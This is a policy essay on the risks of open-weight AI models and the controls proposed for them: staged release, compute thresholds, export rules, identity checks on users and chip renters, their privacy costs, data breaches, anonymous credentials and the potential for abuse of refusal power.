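| What is the threat? | Attackers use a flaw after the fix is public but before users have it |
| What risk existed already? | Skilled people could do this by hand |
| What defences existed already? | Automatic updates and the browser's built-in protections |
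| What does the model add? | A working attack for about $1,000, with less need for skill |
| How easily can defenders respond? | Deliver updates sooner, or publish the code later |
| What is uncertain? | How often criminals would succeed against real users |

The added risk looks real but manageable, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can shorten the delay that attackers exploit. A model that helped someone make a dangerous biological virus would be much worse, because nobody can immunize everyone the way Mozilla can update Firefox. The case for restricting open weights therefore depends heavily on what the model can do.

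How risky an open release looks also depends on what it is compared with. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be dangerous. The copies did worse than OpenAI's own closed model o3, and were at most slightly better at biology than other open models. Comparing a model with those that already exist is a sensible way to decide about one release. But if each new model adds 10% to what the last one let an attacker do, every release looks minor, while ten of them multiply the attacker's capability by 2.6. Regulators should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI.

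A mistake with an open model is also permanent, as AISI points out. Companies therefore have reason to test a model before releasing it and to wait when the results are unclear, since they can still release it later. But waiting keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well.

*Responsibility follows control*, a blog post whose author favours open weights, reports that Amodei denied supporting a ban on open models. According to the post, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tests of open models should assume that users will remove the safeguards, as OpenAI assumed when it tested gpt-oss.

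### Could a government keep dangerous weights from spreading?

The export control on model weights that the US dropped in November 2026 covered only unpublished weights, so it wouldn't have affected open models. Tech Policy Press published an argument for going further and banning open models that fail a safety assessment. A ban could apply to the big cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face. It would make the models harder to find and less attractive to honest businesses.

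Banning Chinese models would do less to stop a determined criminal, who can copy a 375-gigabyte model onto a portable drive and run it on a second-hand server. Brookings also warns that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the US had chosen narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

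The most capable open models in these tests are Chinese, so Beijing may have more influence than Washington over what gets published. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and might restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad.

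Alibaba has already released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. Yet in July President Xi Jinping called for both open source and secure, controllable AI. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two.

### Which compromises work?

The present compute threshold is well above what small users need, so it exempts them. Lowering it to eight chips would be a poor way to prevent misuse of finished models, because it would bring thousands of laboratories and small firms under the rules and still miss anyone who runs a model on their own chips.

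A lower threshold makes more sense for training. At a tenth of the November limit, or about 76 H100s, matching Kimi K2.5's training compute would take six years instead of seven months. Renting 76 chips all year costs about $3.3 million, more than most academic groups can spend. A government could therefore require identity checks, but not a licence, at that level without affecting most researchers.

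Staged release gives trusted users a model first and everyone else the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which only selected security partners could access in mid-August 2026. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights later that month. A few weeks is long enough to repair some known flaws in widely used software, but much too short for a hospital to replace old equipment. Staging also can't protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, or against attacks built from later fixes, as in the Firefox experiment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

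Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users. But each of those users would get a full copy, which they could leak. Meta tried this in February 2023, when it shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. If 1,000 users each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Verification works better for access to a hosted model, because the developer keeps the only copy.

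Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models while improving the defensive ones. Refusal training is easy to undo, but it is harder to restore knowledge a model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, filtered out documents about dangerous biology, and the resulting models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Filtering is probably less suitable for cybersecurity, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

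Public compute could restore some of the access that restrictions take away from researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, enough for serious experiments. A public cluster could also let approved researchers study a closed model's weights without downloading a copy, if the developer agreed. But such clusters mainly serve researchers in the country that pays for them, so a university in Kenya would still depend on downloadable models unless richer countries reserved time for foreign users.

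The best evidence that delay helps defenders comes from Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both more capable models and Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them.

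Few organisations are as well prepared as Mozilla, which has security engineers and can send updates to its users automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may get neither early access to a model nor help fixing the hundreds of flaws it finds. If the lag stays at four to seven months, paying people to fix those flaws could improve security as much as delaying the next open model by a few weeks, without taking anything away from the people who use open models.

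## What do these controls cost in privacy, and who could abuse them?

A person who uses a hosted model or rents chips has to hand over information that someone running an open model at home does not, and stricter controls require more of it. Thieves can steal those records and governments can demand them. Whoever runs the controls can also refuse service, and could use that power against critics or competitors.

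### What each control collects

| Control | Information collected | Who holds it | Who might demand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on model users | Identity document, selfie, payment details, prompts | AI company and its verification contractor | Police, courts, opponents in a lawsuit |
| Checks on chip renters | Owners' names, addresses and ID numbers, network addresses, chip-hours | Cloud provider | The same, plus a regulator if the law requires reports |
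| November 2026 rule on renting | A data centre's tenants, their owners and sometimes their clients | Data centre and its supplier | BIS |
| Location checks | Chip's identity and rough position, sometimes a street address | Chip maker or checking service | Commerce Department |
| Chip operating licences | Chip's identity, owner and amount of use | Licence issuer | Government behind the issuer |
| Records of computation | Hashes, training records, power readings | Chip owner | Inspectors |

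Checks on model users reduce ordinary people's privacy the most, because the company can connect an identity document to everything its owner asks the model. A year of prompts may reveal an illness or a failing marriage. Private parties can also obtain such records. In a copyright case in 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and later to give news publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

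Chip records can also be sensitive, even though they mostly concern companies. Each time a chip renews its operating licence, the issuer learns how busy the chip has been. A government that issues licences could follow a developer's training schedule from week to week.

### When identity records leak

On 1 September 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal website was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026) says they came from IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks customers' documents for other businesses. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports the company's preliminary estimate that 13 to 15 million people were affected. IDScan hadn't seen all the stolen data and didn't explain its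 estimate, and the thieves had a reason to exaggerate. If both figures were right, the company would have held ten or more scans per person on average.

IDScan says the intruders had access from April to early September 2026. Krebs found a scan of his licence in the collection, and Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* dates it to June 2025. If IDScan's dates are correct, it still had the scan about ten months later. If the thieves had been copying data for over a year, as they claimed, IDScan missed them for longer than it has admitted. The stolen set also included infrared and ultraviolet images of Krebs's licence, which show hidden security features. Forgers could use these images as templates, so a leak at one identity checker can make other companies' checks less reliable.

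IDScan kept every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan couldn't change that. A study of 26 vendors of such systems by the trade analyst Craig Keefner's website found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images. Keefner criticises the industry for archiving scans that it needs only briefly, to make a yes-or-no decision. American banks must by law keep a description of the document they checked, including its number and expiry date, but they don't have to keep a copy. AI companies could reduce the risk by keeping only such a description.

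A company that deletes most documents may still keep those of customers who appeal a decision. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) disclosed that thieves may have seen the government IDs of about 70,000 users of its chat service. A contractor had used the images to review appeals about users' ages. Users wrongly rejected by an AI company also need a way to appeal, but the company then has to protect or delete the extra documents it collects.

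Persona, which checks documents for Anthropic, also works for OpenAI. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 files of its code on the open internet. The code listed 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026). Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that users' devices already receive this code and that no client necessarily needs every check. His reply reasonably addresses the security concern, but a person taking a selfie still can't tell which checks the client has ordered. In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties asked Persona, IDScan and three similar companies how they store and share data.

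Identity data could still be stolen if governments ran the checks. In October 2026, attackers took personal information linked to about 750,000 national identification numbers from Moldova's public services, according to Biometric Update's *Moldova data breach exposes records linked to 750,000 national ID numbers*.

### Who can demand the records?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a judge's warrant before searching someone's private papers. Records that a company holds about its customers have much weaker protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery used subpoenas to get a suspect's bank records. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no constitutional right to object, because the records belonged to the bank and he had shared the information voluntarily. The Court reached this conclusion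 even though the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep such records.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for long-term records of a mobile phone's location. Police generally need a warrant for these because they reveal so much about a person's life. A year of prompts is arguably at least as revealing. But the name, address and payment history in a KYC file look much more like Miller's bank records, so protecting them would probably require a statute.

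One such statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids cloud providers to volunteer customers' records to the government without legal process. The Global Network Initiative argued in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal conflicted with this law by requiring providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. Congress could remove the conflict by writing an exception, similar to one it made for banks. A 1978 law usually requires federal agencies to notify bank customers before obtaining their records, so that the customers can object, but it doesn't apply to reports of suspicious activity. Banks may not tell customers that they have been reported. If cloud providers reported high-risk customers on the same terms, a start-up could lose access to chips without learning that its provider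 had reported it.

The provider has stronger rights than its customers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A data centre operator could make the same argument about its list of tenants, but it may not want to if the agency requesting the list also decides whether the operator gets its next delivery of chips.

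### Who loses when anonymity goes?

The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks only for foreign customers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, replied that a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. It worried most about people under repressive governments who rely on private file storage and virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet traffic. The Global Network Initiative warned that the collected data would attract government orders and hackers, and that the rule could harm civil-society groups.

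The coalition also disputed the Commerce Department's estimate that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. A bank review can take months, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents one small server. The coalition's members would also have had to pay for the checks. The coalition's point about foreigners is stronger because it doesn't depend on either estimate.

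Several groups would lose more than the average customer. A journalist who searches leaked files with a hosted model creates a log that could help investigators find the source. A dissident may fear that the government will pressure the company's local staff. A security researcher may want to test a flaw anonymously because the company responsible has sued people who reported problems. An identity check is also a barrier for people without identity documents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) puts their number at around 850 million.

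These losses are limited as long as OpenAI and Anthropic check only a few kinds of use, but they would grow quickly if every user had to show a passport. Checks on customers who rent tens of thousands of chips affect almost none of these people, since dissidents don't rent chips on that scale.

### Proving a check without giving a name

An anonymous credential lets somebody prove that they have passed a check without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose a version that proves only that its holder is a real person. It could work like this:

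1. A person shows an issuer, such as a passport office, that they are real. The issuer confirms that it hasn't given them a credential before, then signs a secret number on their phone without seeing it.
2. When the person opens an account with an AI company, the phone combines the secret with the company's name to calculate a pseudonym.
3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a signed secret. The company learns nothing else about the person.
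4. If the person tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym. The company can therefore limit people to one account each, or keep out someone it has banned.

At another company, the phone would produce a different pseudonym. The two companies couldn't match them, even with the issuer's help.

An issuer can sign something without seeing it. The simplest method is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s for electronic payments. A toy version uses remainders after division by 33, with 3 as the issuer's public key and 7 as its secret key.

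1. The user chooses a token, 9, and a blinding number, 2. They calculate 9 × 2³ = 72, which leaves a remainder of 6, and send the issuer the 6 along with their passport.
2. The issuer checks the passport and calculates 6⁷, which leaves a remainder of 30. It sends back the 30.
3. The user divides 30 by the blinding number and gets 15, which is the issuer's signature on the token.
4. The user later gives a website the token and the signature, 9 and 15. The website calculates 15³ = 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9, so the signature is valid.

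The issuer saw only 6 and 30, and the website saw only 9 and 15. A token of 18 with a blinding number of 5 would also have reached the issuer as 6, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and an extra step that prevents people from inventing matching pairs.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, reviews several systems that already use parts of this approach. Cloudflare and Apple use blind-signed tokens that show only that a user solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. World, a private project, identifies people by scanning their irises and says it has verified about 18 million. The European Commission has urged EU countries to offer an age-checking app by the end of 2026. The app can hold a batch of single-use tokens, each showing that the holder is old enough.

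Such tokens give less privacy than blind signatures. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) explains that websites can't link a person's visits if each token is used once, but that the issuer can still recognise the tokens it issued. An issuer and a website could therefore identify a visitor by comparing records. In 2025 Google proposed creating a proof directly from the data in a modern passport or identity card, which would avoid the need for a separate issuer. That method is very complex, and other cryptographers have yet to verify it.

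An AI company would mainly use these credentials to make it harder to open accounts in bulk. A proxy service that wants 5,000 accounts for illicit distillation would need 5,000 people if the company accepted credentials from only one issuer. If the company accepted credentials from four issuers, each person could open four accounts, so the service would need only 1,250 people.

The proxy could still pay people to lend their credentials. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, an earlier system for proving personhood, rented out their keys. Adler and colleagues suggest regular re-checks and expiry dates, which would make lending less convenient but wouldn't prevent it.

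Anonymous credentials also keep companies from linking one person's abuse across services. If Anthropic bans a hacker who then signs up with OpenAI, OpenAI sees a new pseudonym and can't tell it is the same person. Police who want to find the hacker get only the pseudonym. Allowing the issuer to reveal the name under a court order would help police, but the system would need a record linking names to credentials, which governments could demand and thieves could steal.

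The credential also doesn't hide a name the company learns another way, such as from a payment card, and it doesn't show a customer's purpose or the beneficial owner of a corporate customer. It would therefore suit ordinary access to hosted models, where the company mainly needs to limit the number of accounts. Customers who want GPT-6 Cyber or 48,000 chips should still have to identify themselves.

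### Collecting less about chips

Keefner's complaint about identity scans applies to chips too. Most checks are meant to answer a narrow question, and officials often don't need to keep the evidence behind the answer.

| Question | Record that could answer it | Record that reveals more |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip outside China? | Yes or no, with a date | Coordinates or a street address |
| Does the data centre rent more than 12 million TPP to covered companies? | Total TPP rented to them | Names and orders of all tenants |
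| Did a training run exceed 10²⁶ FLOP? | Yes or no, or a range | Code, data and detailed activity logs |

A signal-delay check can show that a chip is outside China without finding its exact position. Once a chip passed, the checker could record "not in China" and delete the measurements. This protection matters most for small owners, because a single server's address may show where a dissident group works, while the location of a hall with 20,000 chips is rarely a secret.

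Chip counts are harder to keep private. If a data centre tells BIS that it rents 9.5 million TPP to covered companies, BIS can't verify the total without knowing the tenants and their owners. The data centre could withhold the names and let an auditor examine a random sample. That would expose fewer customers, but the auditor might miss a front company, and one may be enough to put the data centre over the limit.

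Deleting records also makes later investigations harder, because the last few measurements before a chip disappears may show when it moved. A checker could keep detailed records for 30 days and after that keep only the result. It could keep the details longer for a chip that failed or didn't respond. Thieves who broke in would then find a month of detailed measurements for most chips instead of years.

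### Who could misuse the power to refuse?

A cloud provider can stop hosting a publisher without a court order. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, shortly after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted the company. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms and denied that the government had influenced it. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal also stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. A licensing or KYC system would give officials more ways to put pressure on providers, because providers would need officials' approval and could be fined for serving the wrong customer.

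Governments could also control who gets credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government might suppress dissent by limiting access to them, and they recommend having several issuers. Having several helps only if services accept an issuer the government doesn't control. Foreign customers have less recourse than citizens because they can't vote against a government that withholds chips.

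Companies might use safety as an excuse to refuse a rival. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the direct access to its models that it gave Windsurf, a coding company that press reports said OpenAI was about to buy. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said openly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A less open company could have called the same customer a security risk. Cloud providers could also misuse what they learn from KYC checks. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, so a start-up that describes its planned training run to one of them is giving that information to a competitor.

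Most wrongful refusals would probably come from caution. The Global Network Initiative points out that the 2024 proposal could have made individual senior managers liable for some failures. A manager would risk a penalty for wrongly accepting a customer but lose only a sale by wrongly refusing one. The safest choice is to reject anyone whose file looks unusual, such as a refugee or an exile group with anonymous donors.

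### Do the safeguards work?

The simplest safeguard is an appeal. A rejected customer should get a reason, a deadline for the appeal decision and a reviewer who didn't make the first decision. OpenAI falls short of this by refusing to explain individual identity checks. Telling someone that their document was unreadable or that their company's ownership was unclear would help impostors very little, though they could learn what to fix from a full explanation.

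Courts can protect customers when the law lets them examine the evidence. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of alleged Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The evidence included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. A judge blocked the decision in March, and the government agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from the list. Companies have less protection under export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A company usually has to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

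Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, to pursue its claim that a New York official had pressured insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. A year later an appeals court ruled that the official was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time. The Supreme Court's ruling would also be useful against officials who pressure cloud providers, but a small laboratory wouldn't have the NRA's money for years of litigation.

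Splitting authority between agencies protects customers only if the voting rules favour them. Several departments vote on who goes on the Entity List. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so any single department can keep it on the list. That rule is reasonable for a suspected weapons supplier, but AI developers would be better protected if keeping them cut off required broad agreement, especially if each refusal expired unless officials renewed it.

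If a regulator published its refusals, outsiders could more easily notice a pattern, such as rejecting only its critics. BIS publishes the Entity List with brief reasons, but export law generally keeps individual licence applications confidential. Companies need some secrecy because an application may reveal their customers and plans. A regulator could instead publish the number of refusals, the reasons and how many it reversed on appeal. There are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, so even those figures might reveal which company it had refused. An independent inspector with access to the full files would therefore have to check for favouritism.
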